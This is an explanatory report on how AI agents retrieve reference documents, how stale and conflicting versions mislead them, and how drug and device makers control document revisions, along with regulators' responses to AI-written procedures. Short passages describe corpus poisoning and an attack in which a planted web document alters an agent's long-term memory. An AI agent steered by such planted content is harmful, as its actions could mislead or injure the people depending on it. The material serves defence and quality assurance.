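# Change control for the documents an AI agent uses as reference knowledge

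## How an AI agent uses a collection of documents

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that looks things up, uses tools and takes steps toward a goal with limited human direction. Much of the information it needs is outside the model, in a reference corpus of policies, manuals, price lists and records that an organisation lets the agent look up and treat as true. These documents change, and an agent that finds an old version may well act on it. Organisations have long handled this problem for human readers through change control, which requires someone to propose, assess, approve and record a change before it takes effect.

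*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a governed document store, gives a constructed example. A procurement agent has to decide whether to approve a vendor. It searches the company's documents for the risk threshold, finds one, and approves the vendor. Six months later an auditor objects. The company had revised the threshold a year before the approval, but the archived policy was still in the same index as the new one, and the search returned the archived one. No log records which version the agent read. The agent had no sign of the error, because the passage was about the right subject and contained a threshold it could apply.

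### From document to answer

A language model's knowledge is limited to what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what this leaves out. Training the model further on such material requires access to its internals and can damage its existing abilities. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from.

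Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks, which are passages that the system stores and fetches as units (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*). Chunks are short. Those compared in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) are 80 to 140 tokens long, roughly a paragraph each (a token is a word or part of one). Cutting at a fixed length is quick, but Tang and colleagues note that it breaks text off mid-thought. It can also separate text from the details that identify its source, as when the version number from the title page ends up in one chunk and the threshold from page four in another.

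An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A small embedding model produces 384 numbers per chunk. The system searches an index, which contains the chunks and their vectors.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$, and the system compares $q$ with the vector $c$ of each chunk. The usual measure, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses, is cosine similarity. For vectors of $n$ numbers it is

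$$\text{score}(q, c) = \frac{q_1 c_1 + q_2 c_2 + \dots + q_n c_n}{|q| \times |c|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose the procurement agent asks, "What is the highest risk score at which we can approve a vendor?" In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers, and the question's vector is (4, 3). The index holds three chunks.

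| Text of the chunk | Standing of its source | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The highest risk score at which staff can approve a vendor is 70." | Replaced a year ago | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "Procurement declines any supplier rated above 50." | In force | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| "Vendors send their invoices to the accounts office." | In force | (−5, 12) | 0.25 |

For the old policy the sum is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. It scores highest because its wording is closest to that of the question. The second column is only for the reader and isn't used in the calculation, so all three scores would stay the same if the company reinstated the old policy and withdrew the new one. If the system passes only the best chunk to the model, the model gets the number 70, and a vendor with a risk score of 60 is approved. If it passes the best two, the model gets both 70 and 50, with no reason to prefer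 either.

In the last step, the system pastes the top few chunks into the prompt. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes an instruction to answer only from the supplied context and labels each chunk with a source and page, but it has no slot for a date, version or approval. The basic index doesn't store these details either. Sulpovar and colleagues point out that it only links a vector and a chunk identifier to a piece of text. When a document changes, the usual software either overwrites the old chunks or relies on identifiers to spot duplicates, and neither method keeps an ordered history of versions. They concede that organisations can build such records on top of the index, though someone has to decide to do so.

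### Relevance and authority

A similarity score measures relevance, which is how closely a passage matches the subject of a question. Relevance is separate from authority. A document has authority when people are supposed to follow it, because the right body issued it and nothing has replaced it.

A document with the current answer can rank far below one that closely matches the question's wording. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) describes a security engineer who asks whether a known flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The original disclosure of the flaw matches the question almost word for word, and it reports that no fix exists. Two months later, the developers published a release note announcing the fix, but in different terms ("fixed in version 4.17.12"). That note ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents, so a system that passes on only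 the top five, or even fifty, chunks would miss it.

Bacellar's definition of the right target makes the difference exact. Write $d \rightsquigarrow d'$ when document $d'$ supersedes document $d$, and let $A$ be the set of documents that an ordinary similarity search returns. Then

$$\text{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \rightsquigarrow d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}$$

adds to the search results every document that supersedes one of them, and $\text{front}(S)$ keeps only those documents in a set $S$ that nothing else in $S$ supersedes. The search should return $\text{front}(\text{cl}(A))$. In the lodash case $A$ contains the disclosure, $\text{cl}(A)$ contains the disclosure and the release note, and the front is the release note alone. Both operations depend on knowing what supersedes what, and a vector of the text does not supply that.

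Bacellar then counted how often a search got this right within its first five results. Ordinary vector search did so 27% of the time on security advisories, 17% on overruled decisions of the US Supreme Court and 6% on drug records from the US Food and Drug Administration. A two-stage search, which finds a relevant document and then looks up later documents about the same package, case or drug, reached 98%, 93% and 77%. On questions where a patch existed, the model GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the software as unpatched 39% of the time with ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage search. In these fields the later document tends to use different words from the earlier one, so the figures are probably a poor guide to how search would perform on an ordinary company handbook.

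Handbooks have the opposite problem, because a new version of a policy usually repeats most of the old one. If a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", as in the example in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), both versions score almost identically against any question about the time limit, and their order is close to chance. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for, keeping every version in one store. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, vector search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions. Keyword search, which scores shared words instead of vectors, did so for 59.2%. Many systems combine the two methods because they miss different passages, but neither takes dates into account here.

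### Stale, conflicting and planted documents

Three faults in a corpus follow from this gap between relevance and authority, and they call for different remedies.

A stale document is a genuine, once-correct document that is still in use after its content has stopped being true or in force. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They added a single outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the correct answers from Llama models and 37% of those from Qwen models became wrong. An explicit instruction to follow the document, similar to the one in the standard template, raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Greater ability gave little protection. GPT-5.5, a much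 stronger model, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own but got 74 of them wrong when given an outdated document.

A visible date may not be enough to solve this. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the same text was valid in one trial and out of date in the next. The models' answers shifted only a little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may infer more from a bare date, but the experiment suggests that an explicit end date helps much more than a publication date from which the model must infer whether the guidance still applies.

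A version conflict exists when two versions of a document, or two documents in one corpus, answer the same question differently. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives an example from construction. A 2020 contract specifies Grade 25 concrete for a station box, but two later amendments change the clause, and the correct answer is Grade 40. A standard search returns matching passages from all three documents because they all mention the concrete for the station box.

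Sorting the results by date is an easy fix, but it is less effective than it seems. In Murshed's test, it brought the current version to the top for 92.5% of questions, but the old version remained among the first five results nearly every time. One of the two language models tested gave worse answers from the sorted results than from the unsorted ones. Evidently, moving an old version down the list is not as good as removing it from the store.

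Documents can conflict even when none of them is outdated. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues had experts sort the web search results for 458 questions by the kind of disagreement they contained. The disagreement came from outdated information for 62 questions and from conflicting opinions or research findings for 115. An agent should follow the more recent source in the first case and report the disagreement in the second. When two company policies are both in force and contradict each other, their dates can't determine which one to follow, so whoever owns the policies has to decide.

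The remaining fault is corpus poisoning, the planting of false documents in a reference corpus to steer the system's answers. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation behind only 5 of their 458 questions, which they attribute partly to search engines demoting unreliable pages. A company's own document store may lack that filter. Unlike a stale document, a planted one was never authoritative. An attacker can also word it to match the expected question and give it today's date, so a rule that prefers the newest document, though useful against stale text, helps the attacker.

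The faults can occur together. In the vendor example, the archived policy was stale and created a version conflict with its successor, but the agent retrieved only the archived one. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on company documents, describes how a system that retrieves only the superseded document reports outdated information as fact.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

When a chatbot quotes an old threshold, a person has the chance to doubt it, but the procurement agent acted on the threshold itself and approved the vendor. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". These tools may send payments, change files or write to databases, and some of those effects are irreversible, as Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based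 AI Agents*. What the tools return typically goes straight back into the model's working text with no mark of how far to trust it.

The designer of a fixed system decides when it searches. Tang and colleagues explain that in an agent, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, and each result can influence the next query. An outdated document found early may therefore shape all the agent's later searches. Many agents now skip the index for part of their work and open files directly, guided by folder names and timestamps. Anthropic lists avoiding stale indexes, which have fallen behind the files, as an advantage of this approach. The agent can still open an outdated file that nobody has removed from the folder.

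An agent on a long task also writes down what it has learned and reads it back later, sometimes in another session. If the procurement agent notes that the vendor threshold is 70, the note remains after the policy it came from is deleted. Chu describes an attack in which a document planted on the web alters an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and affects an unrelated task weeks later.

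Outdated conclusions in an agent's memory can cause errors even without an attacker. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests what happens when someone corrects a fact in an agent's memory but leaves a conclusion the agent had drawn from the old fact. Over 462 questions, accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion and 99.6% without it. When an unrelated statement of the same form and length replaced the conclusion, accuracy was 99.1%, so the harm came from the content rather than the extra text. The longer the original error stood, the more conclusions the agent had drawn from it, and the less it helped to correct only the source.

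## Document control in the making of medicines and medical devices

A factory worker who follows outdated instructions can spoil a batch of medicine, just as the procurement agent approved a vendor using an old threshold. Makers of medicines and medical devices guard against this with document control, the rules by which an organisation approves, issues, revises and withdraws its documents. A typical controlled document is the standard operating procedure (SOP), a set of written instructions for a task such as cleaning a tank or testing a sample.

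### The rules in force and the European draft

The US rules for making medicines appear in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), available in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 211.22 requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under section 211.100, the departments concerned draft, review and approve production procedures and any changes to them, and the quality control unit must also review and approve them. Staff must follow the approved procedures, and record and justify any deviation.

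Medical devices come under a separate rule, which changed on February 2, 2026, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. Section 820.40 used to set its own requirements for document control. That section is now blank in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), and section 820.10 requires manufacturers to comply with ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers whose clause 4.2.4 covers document control. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the FDA judged the standard as a whole to be "substantially similar" to the old rule.

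The old rule and ISO 13485 differ in detail. Clerkin, Martin and colleagues (2017) compared them clause by clause in *Comparison of 21 CFR Part 820 to ISO 13485:2016*. The old rule required the record of a change to include a description of the change, the other documents it affects, the approver's signature, and the approval and effective dates. ISO 13485 adds requirements for controlling documents from outside the company, preventing loss of documents, and keeping at least one copy of an obsolete document. Clerkin and colleagues estimated that companies would need minor to moderate effort to adapt.

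Other industries also use these practices. ISO 9001, a quality management standard for any industry, covers documents in clause 7.5, including those from outside the organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Control of documents* lists similar controls, including approval before use, clear version status and measures to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents.

In Europe, the relevant text is Chapter 4 of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, whose current version dates from June 30, 2011. In July 2025, inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, published a draft replacement, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*. The regulators had finished reviewing comments on the draft by April 2026, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report from an industry conference. The target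 date in the inspectors' work plan is the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's summary, *EMA: New Plans for the EU GMP Guide*. The 2011 chapter applies until the regulators adopt the new one. Some of the draft's requirements, such as an inventory of documents, were already in the 2011 chapter, as *New EU GMP Guide Chapter 4 on Documentation* reported at the time.

### Writing and approving a new version

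In an invented example, a factory makes a pain-relief cream. Under version 3 of its cooling procedure, operators cool the mixture to between 40 and 45 °C before they add the next ingredients. Crystals sometimes form near the bottom of that range, so an operator suggests raising the range to between 45 and 50 °C.

The operator starts with a change request, as the FDA's own testing laboratories do under the *ORA Lab Manual Vol. II* (2023). Laboratory staff may not amend a document by hand, and people familiar with the task are supposed to write the draft. The request prevents private corrections, such as someone pencilling a new temperature on one copy while every other copy keeps the old one.

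A good request also names the other documents that the change affects, as the old device rule required. In the cream factory, these include the master production record, which contains the approved formula and manufacturing instructions for a product. If only the SOP changed, the factory would have a version conflict between two approved documents, and an operator who cooled the mixture to 47 °C would comply with only one of them.

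Someone who knows the process then reviews the draft to catch any change that would fix one fault but cause another elsewhere. Reviewers in the FDA laboratories check a draft for technical accuracy and for conflict with other procedures. In the factory, a chemist might ask whether the active ingredient remains stable at 50 °C, which the operator who saw the crystals had no reason to consider.

The production manager and the quality unit then approve the draft. Production staff are under pressure to get batches out and may too readily accept a change that makes this easier, so the quality unit's approval keeps them from authorising such a change on their own. Master production records get a stricter check. Section 211.186 of the eCFR requires one person to prepare and date the record and sign it by hand, and a second person to check it independently and sign it.

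A signature assigns responsibility only if its meaning is clear. Under the PIC/S draft, the company should identify who may sign, ensure they are qualified, and specify whether a signature means authorship, review or approval. Each document should also have a unique identifier and unambiguous contents. Otherwise, a manager could sign one draft of the cooling procedure while the factory issued another under the same title.

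### Bringing the new version into use

After a revised procedure is approved, an operator who has cooled the cream to 42 °C for three years may go on doing so without looking at the document. Section 211.25 of the eCFR therefore requires training in the particular operations that an employee performs and in the written procedures that relate to them. The training must continue throughout employment, often enough to keep staff familiar with the rules. *Managing cGMP Documents Under a Document Management System (DMS)* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes software that takes a new SOP through staff training and extra approvals before its release.

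Training takes time, which is one reason to give a document an effective date, the date from which people must follow it. Suppose the quality unit approves version 4 on March 3 and makes it effective on March 17. Until then, version 3 is still the correct procedure. On March 17, every shift switches to version 4. Without a common date, the day shift might cool to 47 °C while the night shift cooled to 42 °C.

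Clause 4.51 of the PIC/S draft says only that "the effective date should be defined", so a company can decide how long to allow between approval and that date. In the system NIH describes, a document takes effect once the last required person signs it. A factory using that system would have to finish its training before the last signature.

Operators work from copies of an approved original, called the master document, and clause 4.50 of the draft requires a copying process that introduces no errors or alterations. Section 211.188 of the eCFR is more concrete. It requires US drug makers to keep in each batch's file an accurate reproduction of the master production record that someone has checked, dated and signed. The check guards against a missing page or a misprinted temperature. The copy also preserves the instructions that applied to that batch, so an investigator can see them years later.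 The company in the vendor example had no comparable record of what its agent had read.

A controlled copy is one whose location the company records, so that it can replace or withdraw the copy when the master changes. Nobody promises to update an uncontrolled copy. The FDA laboratories treat every printout from their document system as uncontrolled, mark it as such, and expect staff to check the system each time they use a document. For documents that people need only briefly, NIH describes software that prints an expiry date on the copy. These measures are meant to keep people from following an old photocopy they find in a drawer after the procedure has changed.

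A company has to know which documents it has before it can control them. Clause 4.48 of the draft repeats the requirement for an inventory. A document outside the inventory may have no owner and no review date, and nobody will think to withdraw it. An inventory can also reveal a local duplicate, such as a "quick guide to cooling" that one team wrote for itself and still uses.

Some of the documents a factory depends on come from outside. The maker of the cooling tank may revise its manual without asking the factory, and perhaps without telling it. The FDA laboratories keep lists of external documents, including instrument manuals, test-kit instructions, standards and journal articles. They periodically review these lists and update their own procedures to reflect relevant revisions. Otherwise, an internal SOP with every required signature could specify an instrument setting that no longer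 exists.

### Withdrawing and keeping the old version

When version 4 takes effect, version 3 is superseded and must be removed from the factory floor. Clause 4.54 of the PIC/S draft requires control over the issuing, revision, superseding and withdrawal of all documents, with a history of revisions. In the FDA laboratories, a quality manager removes the old electronic file from open access, has physical copies collected, and makes sure affected staff are notified. Without that notice, people may look for the familiar document and print it from wherever they find it. The laboratories added the notice requirement only in the 2023 revision of their manual.

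Labels are subject to stricter rules than procedures. A drug maker must destroy obsolete labels under section 211.122 of the eCFR. Section 211.125 also requires it to compare the number of labels issued with the numbers used and returned, and to investigate discrepancies beyond a narrow limit. Companies that inspect every label by approved methods can skip this count. The PIC/S draft suggests a similar count for numbered blank forms. Counting lets a company verify that it has withdrawn every copy. If it issued six copies and got five back, it knows that one has not been returned.

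Workstation clearance provides another check just before work begins. Clause 4.34 of the draft requires processing instructions to include a check that the workstation is clear of "previous products, documents or materials not required for the planned process". Clause 4.35 has the same check for packaging, and the batch record must show that someone carried it out. Clearance removes old copies missed during withdrawal, as well as valid documents that belong to a different job. For example, a second cream might have its own approved, current cooling procedure, with a range of 55 to 60 °C, and an operator who followed it by mistake would ruin the first cream.

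A procedure can go out of date without anyone proposing a change. The factory might replace its thermometers or buy an ingredient from a new supplier, and nobody may think to check the cooling SOP. Periodic review is the remedy, and the FDA laboratories review each document at least every two years. Section 211.180 of the eCFR requires US drug makers to review a representative number of batches at least once a year, along with complaints, recalls and investigations, to see whether specifications or procedures need to change. Because this review starts from what happened to the product, it can reveal a faulty procedure that would look fine on rereading.

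The company must keep version 3 after withdrawing it. If a patient complains about a tube of cream made in February, an investigator needs the instructions operators were given then, not version 4. Clerkin and colleagues note that ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to keep an obsolete document for at least the lifetime of the devices made under it. US drug makers keep batch records for one year after the batch expires. Under the PIC/S draft, the period is one year after expiry or five years after certification for release, whichever is longer. For a batch certified in March 2027 with an expiry date of March 2029, the US period would end in March 2030 and the draft's in March 2032.

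Investigators must be able to find a withdrawn version of a document, but operators should never come across it, so factories give the two groups different access. The FDA laboratories keep archived documents in the same system as current ones, but ordinary staff can open only the current revisions.

### A change outside the system

The cream example is loosely based on a real case, described in the FDA's warning letter *Cosmetic Solutions, LLC* (2024). FDA investigators inspected the company, a Florida maker of over-the-counter drugs, in September 2023. One batch had crystallised while staff were cooling it to the target temperature. The company widened the temperature range beyond its predetermined limits for that batch and later ones, and added a heating step to a later batch. It had a written change control procedure but did not follow the required steps for either change.

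Under US rules, staff may depart from a procedure if they record and justify the deviation, which allows an urgent response to an unexpected problem. But a deviation concerns a particular event. By using the wider range for later batches, Cosmetic Solutions in effect adopted a new procedure without anyone assessing it as one.

The company replied that it had revised its change control procedure and considered the matter closed. The FDA disagreed because the company hadn't evaluated how the changes affected the quality of the drug, or checked whether staff had changed the manufacture of other drugs in the same way. A better procedure for future changes would not fix any problems with products already made. The FDA asked for an assessment of the whole change management system, including how the company would determine whether a change had worked.

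The letter doesn't link the new temperatures to any injury, and they may even have improved the product. The FDA classed the company's drugs as "adulterated" because its manufacturing methods and controls didn't meet the rules. The law doesn't require proof that a particular tube was defective. The letter also cites untested ingredients, microbes in the water system and inadequate validation of cleaning. The case therefore shows how a change can go through without review, but not how much harm the missing review caused.

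### Does document control reduce errors?

The case for document control is based mainly on reasoning about how errors occur and on what inspectors find, neither of which shows how many errors document control prevents. The FDA wrote that ISO 13485 provides a similar level of assurance to the old device rule, but comparing two sets of requirements can't establish how well either works. NIH credits document management software with reducing the risk of incomplete documentation, incorrect forms and missing signatures, but gives no figures. Those are also paperwork errors, and a factory that eliminated them all could still make a production error, such as cooling a cream to the wrong temperature.

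Practitioners sometimes point to the cost of failure instead. *Evolution of GMP Documentation* (2025), an article on a quality management blog, puts the industry's cost from data integrity violations at billions in remediation and lost revenue. But data integrity concerns whether records are complete and truthful, which is much broader than whether operators had the current instructions. The cost of a violation also depends partly on how severely regulators respond.

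The effect of document control is hard to measure well. Every legal manufacturer in a market has to follow roughly the same rules, so there is no natural comparison group without them. Companies also adopt document control together with training, testing and inspection, and it would be difficult to separate the effects. Recorded errors may even rise at first, because cooling a mixture to 47 °C counts as a deviation only if an approved document sets the limit at 45 °C. A more useful study might follow several factories that introduce a new document system at different times, and count the batches each factory makes from superseded instructions before and after the change.

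Without such a study, some steps still seem more likely to work than others. Withdrawal works almost automatically, because an operator can't follow a copy that is no longer there. Recording where copies are kept and counting those returned help just as directly. Review and approval depend on somebody paying attention, and the paperwork can look the same whether they did or not.

A common criticism is that people sign without reading. The PIC/S draft devotes twelve clauses to signatures, covering who signs, when, with what authority and for what purpose. A manager who approved the cooling procedure in ten seconds could still satisfy all of them. Extra signatures may not help much, because if five people have to approve a document, each has some reason to assume that the other four will read it carefully. It is hard to know how often people sign without reading, because the signature looks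 the same either way.

Critics also object to the volume of paperwork. *EMA: Chapter 4 - new Requirements for GMP Documentation?* (2025) describes the growth of the Chapter 4 draft from 9 pages to 17 as part of a long-running trend. Longer rules tend to produce longer procedures, which are harder to read at a workbench. Eventually an operator will rely on memory or on an unofficial summary, which reintroduces the uncontrolled copies that document control is meant to prevent.

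Slow updates are probably the more serious problem. If review takes three weeks and training another two, the cream factory spends five weeks telling its operators to use a temperature range that it already suspects is wrong. Delay also gives people a reason to bypass the system. This could be what happened at Cosmetic Solutions, where staff skipped the procedure while a batch was crystallising, although the FDA's letter doesn't give their reason. Regulators also revise their documents slowly. The FDA laboratory manual, which covers how to keep documents current, lists revisions in January 2013, May 2019 and July 2023. These long gaps don't prove neglect, because a periodic review can end with no change.

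Regulators and quality managers say the amount of control should depend on the risk. Under clauses 4.19 to 4.21 of the PIC/S draft, companies should match their measures to the risk to product quality and patients. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes risk management as central to the revised chapter. A spelling correction would not need the full sequence of review, approval and training that a change to a cooling temperature would get.

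NIH describes a short approval route for minor changes and a longer one for new procedures. In the FDA laboratories, the quality manager can make, review and approve a minor change alone, and since the 2023 revision of the manual, staff no longer need a formal request to archive a document. Dropping that request seems particularly sensible, because leaving an obsolete procedure in use is usually more dangerous than withdrawing it a little too early. This is a good argument for making withdrawal easier than approval.

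A weakness of the risk-based approach is that someone has to decide which changes are minor. The FDA manual counts typographical corrections as minor, along with small changes that don't invalidate earlier content. But a change from 45 to 54 °C could be a corrected typing error or a dangerous new instruction, and the two look identical on the page. A safer rule would require full review of any change to a number, unit, date or named material. The risk-based approach also still requires paperwork. Clause 4.21 of the PIC/S draft requires companies to document their rationale and risk assessment when they decide how far data integrity measures should go, including when they decide to do less.

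## Drug regulators on AI that writes or reads controlled documents

Some companies now use AI to write their controlled documents, and others use it to answer questions from documents that people wrote. The FDA has acted against a company over AI-written documents, under rules decades older than the technology. European regulators are still deciding where drug makers may use language models, and their decision will largely determine what an AI system may do with the procedures it reads.

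### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, reports the findings of an October 2025 inspection of a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. Its products included some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The company told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. These documents determine how workers make a drug and what tests it must pass, so an error in one can affect every batch.

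The FDA found that Purolea had failed to check that the documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the quality control unit's approval of procedures and specifications. That paragraph doesn't mention AI or authorship, so a procedure needs the same approval whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI*, calls the FDA's letter the first of its kind to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing, but stresses that the agency was applying its existing standard.

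According to the letter, Purolea also distributed its drugs without the process validation that section 211.100 requires. Process validation means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. The cream factory, for example, might make several batches at its new cooling temperature and test them all before selling any. When investigators pointed out the missing validation, the owner replied that the company hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent, in the FDA's retelling, "never told you it was required".

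Reviewing the AI-written documents might not have solved this second problem. A careful reader can spot a wrong temperature in a procedure, but would notice a missing validation study only if they already knew there should be one. Hubmayr blames automation bias, the tendency to check a computer's work less carefully when it looks complete and professional. That is plausible, but the letter doesn't show how closely anyone at Purolea read the documents, and perhaps nobody there knew enough to notice the missing study.

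Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, the FDA says that "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Approval by a production manager or a second AI agent wouldn't be enough. The FDA also advises Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The audit may well be more useful than the human review, because the company didn't know about process validation.

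The FDA's demand for clearance of AI output is broader than section 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications. An agent's answer to a question about a procedure is also an "output", so the demand could apply to AI that only reads documents. But the FDA's examples are the development of procedures and specifications, and it may have meant only those. Clearance would also be a weak check on a retrieval system. If the agent correctly quoted a superseded procedure, a reviewer who compared the answer with its source would find that they matched.

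Most of the letter has nothing to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released finished drugs without testing them for microbes, didn't test its ingredients adequately, and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit didn't make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA doesn't attribute any of these violations to the AI agents, and they would probably have justified a warning letter on their own. The letter also doesn't identify a particular mistake in an AI-written document, so the case clarifies who is responsible for such documents but isn't evidence of how often they are wrong.

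### Europe's draft annex on AI

An AI system that only reads procedures can still affect a drug if an operator acts on its answer instead of opening the document. In Europe, the most relevant text is draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It grew out of a revision of Annex 11, the guide's rules on computerised systems, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The European Commission published the draft in July 2025, along with a draft of Chapter 4, and took comments until October 7.

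PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that are both static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for other work if qualified, trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

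The draft doesn't explain this exclusion, but the reason may be that its other clauses rely heavily on testing a model before use. Suppose a factory uses a model to check photographs of tablets and reject the damaged ones. The factory can run it on a set of labelled photographs and count the errors. Because the model is static and deterministic, it will give the same results on those photographs next month. A language model may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, so passing a test once is weaker evidence of how it will perform later.

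Retrieval systems don't fit neatly into these categories. The draft's glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are all final, and the language model in a retrieval system can meet that definition. But the system's answers are supposed to change when its documents do. For example, the correct cooling range in the cream factory is 40 to 45 °C on March 16 and 45 to 50 °C on March 17, when version 4 of the procedure takes effect.

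Under the draft's change control clause, 10.1, a company must document any change to the model, the system that contains it or the process in which people use it, and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. It is unclear whether a revised procedure counts as a change to the system. If it does, a site with 500 procedures, each revised every two years, would have about one change to evaluate every working day. If it doesn't, the company could replace the documents that determine the system's answers without checking how the system handles the new ones. A reasonable compromise would be a short standard test after each revision, in which someone asks the system a question whose answer changed in the revision and checks which version it cites.

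The boundary between critical and non-critical uses is also unclear, because the draft doesn't say when an impact counts as direct. An assistant that tells the operator what temperature to use probably has a direct impact on the cream, while one that finds the current procedure for the operator to read probably doesn't, although both rely on the same search.

### Objections to the exclusion

EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 public comments on the draft. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked regulators to allow generative and other probabilistic models in critical applications when a company has rigorously evaluated them and can justify the risk. It argued that allowing only static models would restrict innovation. Trade associations made a similar request at a meeting with regulators in February 2026. According to EMA, the regulators said they had no current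 position on it.

The critics' main complaint is that the draft classifies AI by how it works instead of by what could go wrong. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, discusses this in the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026). He says the drafters have to decide whether to ask how a model affects products and patients, and how a company can reduce the risk, instead of asking whether the model is deterministic.

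Deleting the exclusion wouldn't be enough, because several of the draft's other controls don't work well for language models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, goes through them:

- A company must show that its test questions weren't in the model's training data, but it usually can't inspect that data.
- It should record which features of the input led to a result. A language model can produce an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer.
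- It should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is low. The probability that a language model assigns to its words doesn't measure whether they are true.
- It must keep the model under change control, but a vendor may alter a hosted model without the company's knowledge.

Drapeau still doesn't think variable output should rule a system out. Factories already depend on people whose answers to the same question may vary from day to day, and they manage this variation through training, monitoring and clear responsibility. On this view, a company should qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess when any of these changes. A retrieval system would complicate this because its documents change much more often than its software. The company would have to decide whether a reviewer qualified in February was still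 qualified after 20 procedures had changed.

One AI system can repeat the same mistake for everybody who uses it, whereas different human operators tend to make different mistakes. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case from compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari's practice. A drug company had built an AI tool to classify deviations by risk, and its quality team approved each classification. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and associated words such as "sterile" with high risk, but this site did packaging, so those words were missing. Some of the deviations should have been rated high, but no one had noticed because each classification looked reasonable by itself.

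A retrieval system that keeps finding a superseded procedure could give everyone the same plausible but outdated answer. Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of PIC/S's draft, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's performance and keep records, and may have to review every output. Even a review of every output could miss this error. Comparing the versions cited in a few hundred answers with the list of current procedures would be more likely to find it.

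### The 2026 workshop and the current status

The EMA held a workshop on the exclusion on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts gave their views in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second. The agency's page on the event, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists its questions. Several concern guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The agency asked how reliably guardrails can stop fabricated information, how much human oversight a company would still need, and whether any critical decisions are ones for which no combination of the two would be enough. It also asked how guardrails can remain effective when a model changes through updates, retraining or drift. None of the questions concerns changes to the documents that a model looks up.

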